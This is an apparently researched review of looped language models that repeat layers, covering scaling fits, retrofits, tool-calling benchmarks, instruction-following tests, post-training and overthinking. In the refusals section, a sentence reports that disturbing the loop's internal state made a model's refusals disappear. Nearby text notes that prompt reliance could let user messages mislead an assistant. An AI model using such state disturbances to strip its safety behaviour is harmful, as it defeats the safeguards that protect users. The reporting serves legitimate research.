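L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

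N₁ is the number of parameters that run once, N₂ the number in the loop, r the number of passes, and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, running a layer four times would be as good as having four distinct layers, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The best fit for φ was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

For example, a 20-layer single-pass model with 1 billion parameters has 50 million per layer. The four-pass version stores eight layers, four of them looped, for a total of about 410 million parameters with input injection. Four passes multiply the value of the looped layers by 4^0.46, or about 1.9, so they count as 7.6 layers. Adding the four unlooped layers gives 11.6. The looped model is therefore equivalent to a single-pass model with 580 million parameters, but it takes as much compute to train as the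 one with 1 billion.

The exponent depends on how developers build and train the loop. Sending the gradient back through only the later passes lowered the exponent to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the state between passes and mix them, raised it to 0.65. With them, some two-pass models matched or beat the single-pass ones, although the researchers did not add hyperconnections to the single-pass models. The formula also implies that more passes always help, which is doubtful far beyond the eight tested. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) uses a formula in which the gain has a ceiling.

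The exponent was higher for reading comprehension (0.71) than for stored knowledge (0.58), and hyperconnections raised the reading comprehension exponent to 0.94. So a repeated layer comes closest to replacing a distinct one when the answer is in the prompt, which is encouraging for instruction following. On math word problems and reasoning primitives, the models differed no more than training runs with different random seeds did. Saunshi and colleagues' advantage on these tasks did not reappear, though these models had trained on much less text than theirs.

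Looped models sometimes outperform single-pass models when training time or computation is equal. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), they scored higher on benchmarks than single-pass models with more parameters, after training on the same number of tokens for the same time. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), where training text was scarce, a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on a grammar test, while a 48-layer single-pass model with 350 million parameters and equal computation scored 70.8%. But extra layers lowered scores in that setting. The shallowest single-pass model scored 75.2%, so most of the looped model's lead came from the deep model's low score.

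### A retrofit and its control

Most evidence from larger models comes from retrofits. In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) converted OLMo-2-1B, an open 16-layer model, into a looped model. They kept the first seven and last five layers as they were, looped the middle four, and injected the encoded prompt at every pass. For comparison, they continued training the ordinary 16-layer model on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order.

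This single-pass control scored 44.05% on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The looped model scored 40.86% with one pass and 56.18% with four. A version without injection improved only from 43.90% to 50.80%.

Chen and colleagues matched data and tokens but not computation. With four passes, the looped model applies 7 + 4 × 4 + 5 = 28 layers to each token, 75% more than the control. A 28-layer single-pass model might have gained as much. The control also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. This difference probably doesn't explain the gain, because a version trained for eight passes with the control's optimizer scored 56.33%.

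The looped model's own one-pass score is a poor substitute for the control. Using it makes the gain look like 15.3 points instead of 12.1, because training had prepared the weights for repeated use. A version trained for an average of 32 passes had 4.09% accuracy with one pass and 57.01% with 32, but most of that rise reflects how badly the model works when stopped early. The same caution applies to any test that varies the number of passes in a single model, including tests on the research version of Inkling 2 Mini.

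Chen and colleagues' largest reported gain, an average of 46.2% relative to the control across six math tests, also includes the effect of a later round of training in which the looped model learned from its own answers. The control got no such round. In a separate test that gave both kinds of model the same budget for this extra training, the best single-pass result on GSM8K was 47.46% and the best looped result was 60.50%, but the looped model again used more computation per token.

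### Looping does not add stored knowledge

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping helps a model store facts. They invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, choosing each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random. Because a model can't guess one random detail from another, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information it had memorized. Small models stored about two bits per parameter, whether they ran their layers once or four times.

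At two bits per weight, 12 layers with 0.6 billion weights could store about 1.2 billion bits, and 24 distinct layers could store twice as much. Running the 12 layers a second time would not change how much they could store.

Loops did help models use what they had learned. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing out steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model that ran two layers six times got 78.0% right, while a model with 12 distinct layers and equal computation and training got 34.8%.

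Larger models show the same division. Thinking Machines found that Inkling 2 Mini answers factual questions about as well as other models of its size. The company relies on search and other tools to make up for the model's missing knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' retrofit, four passes changed scores on two factual recall tests by about one point or less compared with the control, while scores on three reading tests rose by five to seven points.

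This matters for instructions that depend on facts. Suppose a company tells its assistant never to recommend a competitor's products. A model that doesn't know who makes a certain phone can break this rule however many passes it runs. If it does know, more passes might help it connect the fact to the rule. A looped model can store as much knowledge as a single-pass model with the same number of parameters, but at equal computation it has fewer parameters and less room for facts, so it may break such rules more often. The company can avoid much of the problem by listing the competitors' products in the prompt.

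Developers can also add memory separately from looping. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), looping mainly improved results in mathematics, while trainable memory banks helped recover performance on common-sense questions.

### A useful bias or cheap depth

These results may mean that looping gives a model a useful bias. Training may favor general procedures over memorized answers because the same weights have to work on every pass. Saunshi and colleagues found that, at equal perplexity, looped models did better than single-pass models on open-book questions and math problems but not on closed-book questions.

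*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, models could label characters using either examples in the prompt or associations learned in training. Looped models relied more on the prompt than a single-pass model of full depth did. A similar bias could help an assistant follow a company's unusual rule when the rule conflicts with what it learned in training. It could also make a customer's message more likely to mislead the assistant, since that message is in the prompt too.

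Another interpretation is that looping adds depth while using little extra memory. When Saunshi and colleagues trained small models on addition, hops through a string and chained arithmetic, the looped models only matched single-pass models of equal depth, although some looped models did better on Zhu and colleagues' nested arithmetic. Depth can also be more useful than size on tasks that need many serial steps. *SanSi* (2026) compares a looped model with a single-pass model that has three times as many parameters. On one set of puzzles, the looped model could handle chains of 3 steps after one pass and 11 after four, while the larger model could handle only 3. But the larger model was slightly better on a broad mix of tasks.

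The benefit of extra computation also depends on how the layers are repeated. Berghaus and colleagues looped nine middle layers of a 28-layer model four times, for an effective depth of 55. Repeating the nine layers as a block raised accuracy on the longer reasoning problems by 8.7 points. Repeating each layer four times before moving to the next raised it by at most 1.7 points, with the same weights and number of layer applications. So the gain came from running the whole block again, which either reading can explain.

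The two readings are compatible, and the bias may not require a loop. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, the 24 similar layers scored 36.4% on math problems, more than the 12 layers run twice, and their perplexity was no worse. Depth-grown models, whose developers duplicate middle layers during training and then let the copies diverge, also made better use of the prompt. Once trained, both kinds are ordinary single-pass models. A developer with enough memory could perhaps get the benefits of the bias this way, and the main reason to loop would then be to save memory.

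### Controls for a claim about adherence

To show that looping itself improves instruction following, researchers would need to train at least three models: one with 12 layers run once, one with 12 layers run twice, and one with 24 distinct layers run once. All three should get the same pretraining text and the same instruction tuning. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each model, since Zhu and colleagues found that looped models need lower rates, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

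If the looped model followed more instructions than the 12-layer model but no more than the 24-layer model, the result would support looping as a way to save memory. If it also beat the 24-layer model, that would be evidence that looping gives a model a useful bias. The researchers would still have to check that the gain was specific to following instructions, for instance by comparing how well the models follow instructions when their perplexity is equal.

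Mixture-of-experts models allow an even closer match. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains that loops add computation without adding parameters, while experts add parameters without adding computation per token. By adjusting both, *SMELT* (2026) closely matched total parameters, computation per token and cache size at once.

Researchers should also account for written reasoning. A looped model that uses twice as much computation per token but writes half as many tokens uses about the same amount per answer, so researchers should either fix the length of the reasoning or count the computation for the whole reply. They should also run each test both with and without the necessary facts in the prompt. Otherwise, an error caused by missing knowledge, such as which phones a competitor makes, will look like a failure to follow instructions.

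## Measured effects on instructions, tool use and refusals

No one appears to have run that full comparison for instruction following. The closest published test covers tool calls, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as look up an order. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, found that looped models often did better when a task needed several calls, although the comparisons don't rule out other explanations. There is also some evidence on refusals, which depend on rules a model learned in training.

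### Why a tool call is a strict test

A model calls a tool by writing a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. Suppose the customer-service assistant's prompt lists a refund function, which takes an order_id and an amount, and a customer wants 20 euros back on order 4471. The correct call is refund(order_id=4471, amount=20). The assistant has to pick the function from the list in its prompt, use the argument names given there and copy the order number exactly. If it writes "order" instead of "order_id", the software will probably reject the call, and if it gets a digit of the order number wrong, the refund goes to the wrong order. Small errors like these matter more than they do in a written reply, which may still help the customer if it is a sentence too long.

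Tasks that need several calls are harder because every call has to be right, as with a list of constraints under an all-or-nothing rule.

Tool-calling scores reflect both instruction following and general ability, because the model has to work out which function will achieve what the user wants. A failed call is therefore not always a failure to follow instructions. Of the possible errors, calling a function that isn't on the list of available functions is the closest to just breaking a stated constraint.

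### What the tool-calling study held equal

Popescu and colleagues compared both sizes of Ouro with ordinary models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They also compared retrofits of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, with the single-pass originals. They fine-tuned every model on the same synthetic tool-calling conversations, with the same learning rate and number of rounds through the data. For each model, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

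This equalizes the fine-tuning data and settings but not the computation. In the main comparison, the retrofits ran their loops eight times for each token, while their parent models ran each layer once. The retrofits had also received extra training during conversion, so any gain could come from the loop, the extra computation or the extra training. The Ouro comparison is even less controlled, because Ouro, Qwen3 and Llama had entirely different pretraining.

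The researchers used three benchmarks:

- BFCL gives a model one or more tools and checks whether it writes the right call or calls. It ignores differences in formatting. None of the calls depends on the result of another.
- NESTful has 1,861 tasks in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Its main score is the share of tasks in which running the model's calls produces the right answer.
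- API-Bank mostly asks for a single call in the course of a conversation.

### Retrofits against their parents

The table gives the percentage of BFCL tasks that the fine-tuned models got right.

| Task | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-1B, looped | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, one tool offered | 59.2 | 55.0 | 29.8 | 43.5 |
| One call, several tools offered | 50.0 | 58.0 | 28.5 | 40.5 |
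| Several calls to one tool | 14.5 | 26.5 | 14.0 | 31.0 |
| Several calls, several tools offered | 12.5 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| All tasks | 39.1 | 41.8 | 21.4 | 32.9 |

Looping helped most on tasks that needed several calls to the same tool, where it roughly doubled both models' scores. Popescu and colleagues conclude that loops mainly help with tasks that combine several calls, but the rest of the table supports this less well. Scores barely changed on the hardest tasks, which combine several calls with a choice of tools. Those scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests that there were 200 tasks and that Llama's gain amounts to about two of them. Llama also gained nearly 14 points on the simplest tasks, while OLMo lost four.

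On API-Bank, looping lowered OLMo's share of correct calls from 37.1% to 34.0% and raised Llama's from 16.3% to 17.9%. The benchmark also includes the share of outputs that a program could read as a call, correct or not, which directly measures whether the model kept to the required format. Looping reduced this share in both models, from 99.5% to 90.7% for OLMo and from 55.3% to 43.4% for Llama.

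The looped Llama broke the format more often than its single-pass parent, but was right more often when it followed the format. About 41% of its readable calls were correct, compared with 29% of its parent's. For OLMo, the figure was about 37% for both the looped model and its parent. A business that needs valid output every time might prefer the single-pass parent, even where the looped model is better at choosing what to do.

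### Ouro against other models

Ouro scores much higher than the retrofits. The first four columns of numbers below are BFCL scores and the last is the main NESTful score, all in percent. "Released" means the developer's instruction-tuned version, without the researchers' fine-tuning.

| Model | One call, one tool | One call, several tools | Several calls, one tool | Several calls, several tools | Nested calls |
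|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, fine-tuned | 91.8 | 90.0 | 67.5 | 55.5 | 19.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 94.3 | 87.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, released | 93.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 95.5 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 | 34.5 |

Among the fine-tuned models, Ouro-2.6B scored far higher than Qwen3-4B on tasks that need several tool calls. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 94.3% on tasks that need one call but 2.5% on tasks that need several calls to the same tool, where its released version scored 87.5%. Both versions have the same number of layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain the gap between them. The fine-tuning evidently failed to teach Qwen3-4B to write more than one call.

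Ouro-2.6B had the same problem before fine-tuning. It scored 80.5% on the simplest tasks but only 2.0% on tasks that required several calls to one tool. Fine-tuning raised the second score to 83.0% without changing the architecture. Success on these tasks depends heavily on whether training taught the model to answer with a list of calls. Ouro may have been easier to teach because its developers included a large amount of instruction data late in pretraining, in the same chat format as the fine-tuning data.

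Llama-3.2-3B is a better comparison, since the fine-tuning worked on it. It slightly outscored Ouro-1.4B on both kinds of task that need several independent calls, and it uses less computation per token than Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers four times. But Ouro-1.4B got twice as many tasks right on nested calls. The fine-tuning may explain part of that gap, since it lowered Llama's score on nested calls from 14.6% to 9.5%.

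The most favorable result for looping is on nested function calls, where Ouro-2.6B scored 37.1% and beat the released Qwen3-8B, which has about three times as many parameters and uses roughly as much computation per token. Loops should help with these tasks because they require serial steps. But Qwen3-8B reproduced the reference solution's whole sequence of calls more often, in 24.6% of tasks compared with 20.4% for Ouro-2.6B, and was better at choosing functions and filling in their arguments. Ouro reached more right answers by routes that differed from the reference. This is a strength, but it doesn't show that Ouro follows the prompt more precisely.

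The looped models had almost no advantage on API-Bank, where most tasks need only one call. Ouro-2.6B and the released Qwen3-8B both made the correct call 79.9% of the time.

### More passes in the same model

Popescu and colleagues also varied the number of passes with the same weights, running Ouro with one to four passes and the retrofits with one, two, four and eight. BFCL scores generally rose with more passes. In Ouro-1.4B and the looped Llama, scores on the simplest tasks stopped improving first, while scores on tasks with several tools or several calls kept improving for longer. Ouro-2.6B gained little on any BFCL task after the third pass. On a fixed sample of 500 NESTful tasks, scores rose with the number of passes in both Ouro models and the looped Llama, though Llama's scores remained far lower.

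One NESTful task shows what can change between passes. The user wanted to turn a list of numbers into a space-separated string, then replace every character other than letters and digits with an underscore. The prompt listed the available tools. Ouro-1.4B wrote the following calls.

| Passes | Calls | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add_and_normalize | The tool is not on the list, and the second call is missing |
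| 2 | string_to_list, then normalize_string | The first tool is not on the list, and the second call refers to the first one's result by an invalid name |
| 3 or 4 | integer_list_to_string, then normalize_string | None |

In one example, the model broke the rule that it could use only the tools provided when it ran one or two passes, but followed the rule with three or four. In other examples, extra passes corrected the order of two calls, removed an unnecessary call, or replaced an argument name that belonged to a different tool. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and do not present them as typical of the model's errors.

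Much of the improvement may arise because looped models perform badly when stopped early. Ouro-1.4B's score on the MMLU exam questions also rises from 41% after one pass to 67% after four. If looping specifically helped tool use, tool calls would keep improving after general performance had levelled off.

The study has other limits, some of which Popescu and colleagues acknowledge. They could not isolate the effect of Ouro's loop because no single-pass version with the same pretraining is publicly available. All three benchmarks are static, so they don't test whether a model can detect a failed call and try again. The results tables give one score per model and don't show how much it would change with another training run.

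### Missing scores on instruction benchmarks

Tool-call tests don't cover most of the instructions companies give an assistant, such as which language to use, how long its answers should be and which words to avoid. IFEval and the newer IFBench test constraints like these, but no one appears to have published scores on either benchmark for a looped model at different numbers of passes. Ouro's developers concentrated on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, science and code. Artificial Analysis gives Inkling 2 Mini an overall index score, but it combines too many abilities to isolate instruction following. Thinking Machines highlights long prompts, stored knowledge and serial reasoning when it describes how its research version changes with more passes.

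Thinking Machines Lab could probably run the missing test quickly, since it already used IFBench in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). That paper reports that Inkling-Small needed less computation than the larger Inkling for comparable performance on instruction following and other tasks. Others can also run the test because the research version of Inkling 2 Mini is public.

The basic experiment would give that model the same IFEval prompts with one to five passes, the range it was trained on, then with up to ten. A program would score each constraint separately. IFEval has a strict score and a loose one, which accepts responses that satisfy the instruction after small changes. Researchers should report the strict score, because a business would have to use the response as the model wrote it.

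IFEval alone is too small to detect a modest effect. At a score of about 80%, the standard error from its 541 prompts is about 1.7 points, so a two-point difference between separate runs means little. The problem is worse for individual constraints. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which describes a Finnish version of the benchmark, counts only 31 prompts that ask for a response in a language other than English, so one extra success raises the score for that constraint by more than three points. Researchers would need many more prompts of each type, and they should compare results on the same prompts across passes, not just the averages.

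Researchers would also need to separate better instruction following from better writing in general. One way is to include the same requests without any constraints, such as a plain request to explain how to reset a phone, and have judges rate the answers without knowing the number of passes. If quality on the plain requests stops improving after three passes but adherence to the constraints keeps rising until five, the last two passes specifically help the model follow constraints. If both rise together, the simpler explanation is that the model works badly in general with too few passes.

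The researchers should run each test with and without written reasoning, since extra passes may matter less when the model can write its instructions out first. This experiment would show whether extra passes help a particular looped model follow instructions. It would not show that a looped model does better than an ordinary one without the matched training described earlier.

### Refusals as standing instructions

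Developers also train models to follow rules that don't appear in the prompt, such as not helping people make weapons. Ouro's developers tested how well it followed such rules, and its responses became less harmful as the number of passes increased.

The developers tested both sizes of the base model on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, using one to eight passes. They always chose the most likely next token and stopped each response after 128 tokens. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the developers also counted the share that received a 5. In both models, harmfulness fell as passes increased, and it stayed low or kept falling beyond the four passes used in training.

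The reasoning-tuned Thinking versions were safer still. With four passes, the smaller model gave three responses rated 5 on 330 requests (0.9%), and the larger one gave one (0.3%). Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a single-pass model, also gave three. These differences are too small to show that any of the three models is safer than the others.

Ouro's safety ratings and its scores on ordinary benchmarks both improved up to four passes, so a loss of capability does not explain the safety improvement over that range. Beyond four passes, that explanation is more plausible. The smaller model's MMLU score falls from 67% at four passes to 64% at eight, and the Thinking versions lose much more on hard mathematics. A less capable model could seem safer because a confused answer is rarely useful to someone planning harm, and the judge's rating does not distinguish such an answer from a clear refusal.

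The developers took the model's hidden states at the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and projected them onto the directions in which the states varied most. With more passes, the two groups moved further apart, and most of the unsafe responses came from questions near the boundary between them. This suggests that extra passes help the model recognize a harmful request, which it has to do before it can apply its rule. The developers did not test whether moving a state across the boundary changed the response.

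Better recognition could also help with ordinary instructions. An assistant that must not discuss refunds with anyone but the account holder has to recognize when a message is about a refund. But refusing a harmful request also means disobeying the user, so a model that became more obedient in general might refuse less often. HEx-PHI has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure whether extra passes make a model refuse too much. A fair test would add requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how many the model answers.

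The noise experiments on Ouro showed that disturbing the loop's state can also make refusals disappear. The number of passes is therefore only one influence on whether a looped model's safety training takes effect.

### How post-training reaches the loop

In post-training, developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and call tools. With a looped model, they also have to decide whether to score only the prediction after the last pass, as Huginn's developers did in pretraining, or the prediction after every pass, as Ouro's did.

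Suppose the correct first word of a reply is "Bonjour", and after each of four passes the model gives it a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

2.30, 1.20, 0.51, 0.22

If training scores only the last pass, the loss is 0.22 and the model has little left to correct. If it scores all four passes equally, the average loss is 1.06, and more than half of the total comes from the first pass. Scoring every pass pushes the model to decide on French early, while with last-pass scoring the early passes can be used for other work, as long as the final word is right.

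Scoring only the last pass still changes the earlier ones, because every pass uses the same weights.

Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro and the retrofits differently in this respect. For Ouro, they kept the objective from its pretraining:

loss = Σₜ p(t) · L(t) + 0.1 · KL(p, uniform)

L(t) is the loss after pass t, and p(t) is the probability that the exit gate stops there. The KL term measures how far those probabilities are from being equal, and discourages the gate from putting all the weight on one pass. The retrofits were trained with a random number of passes for each batch, and only the prediction after the last pass was scored. Another penalty kept the model's predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning. Ouro did far better on nested calls than the looped Llama, but the two also differ in size and pretraining, so the way passes were scored may explain little of the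 gap.

Le and colleagues report a more controlled experiment by Sangmin Bae's team on a looped version of the language model Gemma, which ran its layers twice. Bae's team varied the weight of the loss after the first pass and kept the weight of the loss after the second at 1. The team trained every version on the same 15 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on a set of benchmarks.

| Weight on the first pass | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after two passes |
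|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

Raising the weight made the first pass much more useful on its own, but did not make the final answer noticeably better or worse. Scoring early passes can therefore help a developer who wants the model to be able to stop early.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, raises the same choice. Ouro's developers tried it on mathematics problems and got no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. In one attempt, they let the exit gate choose the pass for each word, but their software always ran all four passes when generating text, so the text did not match the early exits they were training. In another, they fixed the number of passes at four. Training ran normally, but the model still did not improve, possibly because such a small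 model had little left to gain after fine-tuning on millions of examples.

Later work got a large gain by training more than the last pass of the loop. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the words in the better answers more likely. When GRPO is applied to the last pass of a looped model, it directly raises only the probabilities after that pass. A method called RLTT uses the reward for a finished answer to train the predictions after every pass. Le and colleagues report that, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 86.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 with RLTT and 71.6% with GRPO on the last pass alone.

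The token limit may explain part of that gap. Reasoning-tuned models write long solutions, and a model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer gets no credit. Ouro's developers reported 90.9% on the same benchmark for the base model under their own test conditions, so 71.6% probably understates what the model can solve with enough tokens. RLTT could have gained many of its points by shortening the solutions.

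These results are from mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer, and they don't directly measure adherence to instructions. The method could be adapted to do so, because a program can check whether a reply meets constraints as easily as it can check a sum. The customer-service assistant would earn a reward only if its reply was in French, had three sentences and did not contain the company's name. To find out whether the gain carries over to instructions, researchers could train one copy with the reward applied to the last pass and another with the reward applied to every pass, then test both on constraints that neither had practiced.

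## When further passes help and when they undo a correct answer

Later passes in a looped language model rarely change the model's top-ranked token. When they do, they sometimes replace a correct token with a wrong one. Whether looping improves instruction following therefore depends on whether the extra passes correct more errors than they introduce.

### How early a model settles on a token

Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the most likely next token after every pass and noted the pass after which it no longer changed. In six of their eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were final after the first pass. In LoopUS, a third were final after one pass and 96% after two. Only Huginn settled gradually, with a third of its tokens final after the first pass and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes.

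In the six models that settled early, 73% to 88% of the total change in next-token probabilities came in later passes, after the top token was fixed, and the gap between the top two candidates kept growing. When a model samples its tokens, this makes it less likely to pick an unlikely one, which helps if the top token is correct. It makes no difference when the model always picks the top token. Harder problems did not lead to more revisions. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest competition mathematics problems.

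Chen and colleagues found even fewer changes in their retrofit of OLMo-2-1B. The top token stayed the same across all four passes at 95.6% of positions. When the final token differed from the first pass's choice, it was already among the first pass's top five 99.4% of the time, so the extra passes mostly reordered candidates that the first pass had ranked highly.

### How a few changed tokens redirect an answer

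These rare changes matter because each chosen token becomes part of the input for every later one. If the customer-service assistant's top choice changes from "Hello" on the first pass to "Bonjour" on the third, that one change can set the language of the entire reply. At Chen and colleagues' rate, a 100-token solution would contain four or five changed choices on average. If the changes were independent, only about 1% of such solutions would contain none. So the retrofit's 15-point gain in accuracy on school mathematics between one pass and four is not surprising.

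Some tokens also affect the final answer more than others. Yu, So and Park (2026) found in *LoopCD* that for most tokens in Huginn's reasoning, the top candidate's lead grows from pass to pass. For 10% to 15% of tokens, the model becomes confident early and then starts to revise its choice. These unstable tokens are often numbers, arithmetic signs or words such as "So" that begin a new step. Replacing unstable tokens in correct solutions to school mathematics problems made 52.9% of the solutions wrong, while replacing stable tokens made 31.3% wrong.

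That gap may be partly because changing a number does more damage than changing an article. But Yu and colleagues also lowered the scores of tokens that an early pass had favored. This raised Huginn's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.4% when applied at every position, and to 35.7% when applied only at the unstable positions. Among numbers alone, it helped at unstable positions and slightly hurt at stable ones, so the instability itself seems to matter.

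### Counting fixes and breaks

Overthinking occurs when further passes turn a correct intermediate prediction into a wrong one. Whether an extra pass helps on average depends on how often the model already follows the instruction. Suppose an extra pass fixes 30% of the replies that break an instruction and spoils 6% of those that follow it. If the model followed the instruction in 50 of 100 replies, the pass fixes 15 and spoils 3, which raises the number that follow it to 62. If the model already followed it in 90, the pass fixes 3 and spoils about 5, which lowers the number to about 88.

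In general, let *a* be the share of replies that are right before the pass, *f* the share of wrong ones it fixes and *b* the share of right ones it breaks. The change in accuracy is

*f*(1 − *a*) − *ba*

which is positive only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*). In the example, the limit is 0.30/0.36, or about 83%. A pass that helps a weak model can therefore harm a reliable one, even if it works in exactly the same way.

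Olszowiec and colleagues counted the tokens that went from wrong to right (fixes) and from right to wrong (breaks) between the first pass and the last. The table gives each count as a percentage of all scored tokens, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Right after first pass | Fixed | Broken | Right after last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 58.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 46.3 |
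| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 60.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 45.2 |
| LoopUS | 24.0 | 20.1 | 2.1 | 42.0 |
| Parcae | 36.8 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 40.2 |
| Huginn | 45.4 | 19.1 | 2.5 | 62.0 |
| Rec-OLMo | 43.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 45.3 |

Out of 1,000 tokens, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gets 484 right after the first pass. Later passes correct 70 wrong tokens but make 91 right ones wrong, which leaves 463 right. Huginn starts with 454 right and ends with 620, after later passes correct 191 and make 25 wrong.

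These figures measure how well a model predicts the next token of the prompt, where the true token is known. They don't measure the quality of its answers. A model reading "reply in French" gets credit for predicting "French" after "reply in", whether or not it then replies in French. Reasoning tuning teaches a model to write solutions, so the Thinking models' later passes may have become worse at predicting prompts without becoming worse at answering them.

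The researchers also ran Ouro for six passes, although its developers trained it with four. The smaller base model peaked at 60.5% and fell to 58.0% by the sixth pass. The extra passes can't fully explain the decline in the Thinking models, because on most prompt sets these predicted best after only one or two passes.

Huginn made 95% of its gain by the eighth to tenth pass, then levelled off without getting worse. Training with random numbers of passes probably helped prevent a decline. LoopUS also levelled off, although it receives the prompt only once, so a loop can avoid getting worse without receiving the prompt again on later passes.

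For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, some earlier pass had the right prediction and the last pass did not. A majority vote over all the passes never beat the best single pass, so simple voting could not recover these predictions. *Think-at-Hard* (2025) describes a model that avoids some of these errors by making extra passes only on selected tokens. In a model that made a second pass on every token, that pass corrected 8.7% of predictions but turned 2.1% of correct ones into errors. The selective model skipped 93% of the extra passes and still scored 3.8% to 4.4% higher than an Ouro-style model trained on the same data.

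### Why a loop can lose a finished solution

In most loops, each pass's output replaces the previous state, so a correct result is lost unless every later pass preserves it. Li and colleagues, who developed the puzzle solver InfiLoop, report such losses in a version of the Tiny Recursive Model. Its accuracy on very hard sudokus peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. In the second half of a 72-update run, it changed 20.9% of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once. It also lost 19.7% of its solutions within 36 updates of finding them. The researchers attribute these losses to noisy updates that overwrite correct deductions, leaving later passes to work from a damaged state.

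Their own solver, InfiLoop, keeps a weighted running summary of past states. It treats the output of each pass, z(t), as a candidate and moves the summary, h, part of the way toward it:

h(t) = h(t − 1) + γ(t) · (z(t) − h(t − 1))

γ(t) = e(t) / (βD(t − 1) + e(t))

Here e(t) is the weight that a small trained component gives the candidate, D(t − 1) is the running total of earlier weights, and β is a number below 1 that makes older candidates count for less. If βD(t − 1) is 0.8, a candidate with a weight of 0.2 moves the summary 20% of the way toward that candidate, and one with a weight of 7.2 moves it 90% of the way. The network needs to store only the weighted sum and the total, so its memory use does not grow with the number of passes.

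The step size γ averaged about 0.40 while InfiLoop was searching and jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle. The component learned to give correct boards high weights, although training never labelled them as correct. Every puzzle InfiLoop solved stayed solved for at least 36 more updates, even after the researchers disturbed the state by up to 30% of its size. A version that gave every candidate the same weight solved 84.1% of puzzles, compared with 90.9% for the full model at the same depth, so the trained weights contribute something beyond the smoothing.

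InfiLoop's best score on these sudokus is 97.9%. In a separate study of depth, its accuracy kept rising past 20,000 layer applications, but only from 92.4% at 3,744 to 92.7% at 24,960. That study also included a Tiny Recursive Model retrained with its developer's recipe, which scored 83.7% at the greatest depth. So replacing the state on every pass doesn't always cause the decline that Li and colleagues saw in the first comparison.

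*Proximal Targets* (2026) reports a looped model that makes some correct cells wrong on each pass but corrects more. These small net gains add up over many passes. The model was trained on puzzles with many correct answers, and it solved 0.1% of sudokus after 8 passes, 35.6% after 100 and 97.5% after 2,000. Versions with separate weights for each pass stopped improving by the fifth pass.

Detecting a finished answer would be harder for a language model than for these puzzle solvers, because what counts as finished depends on the instructions in each prompt. GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini also make only two or three passes, so they have fewer chances than the puzzle solvers to undo a correct answer or fix a wrong one.

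### Exit gates and simpler stopping rules

Stopping at the right moment would avoid overthinking and save computation. An exit gate gives a probability of stopping after each pass, assuming the model has not stopped already. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first three passes, the total chance of having stopped is 0.2 after one pass, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 after two and 0.76 after three. If the model stops once this total reaches a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after the second pass.

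Ouro's developers first trained its gate together with the model, using the gate-weighted loss described earlier. Then they froze the model and trained the gate alone to predict whether another pass would reduce the loss.

Olszowiec and colleagues found that the gates fired late by their measure. Ouro's fired 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the top token had stopped changing, and LoopUS's fired 16.6 passes after. But they counted a gate as firing only once its stopping probability rose above 0.5 and stayed there. In the example above, the gate would not have met that criterion by the third pass, even though Ouro's own cumulative rule would have stopped at the second. The comparison also relies on hindsight, because when the top token last changes, nothing in the model shows that it will not change again.

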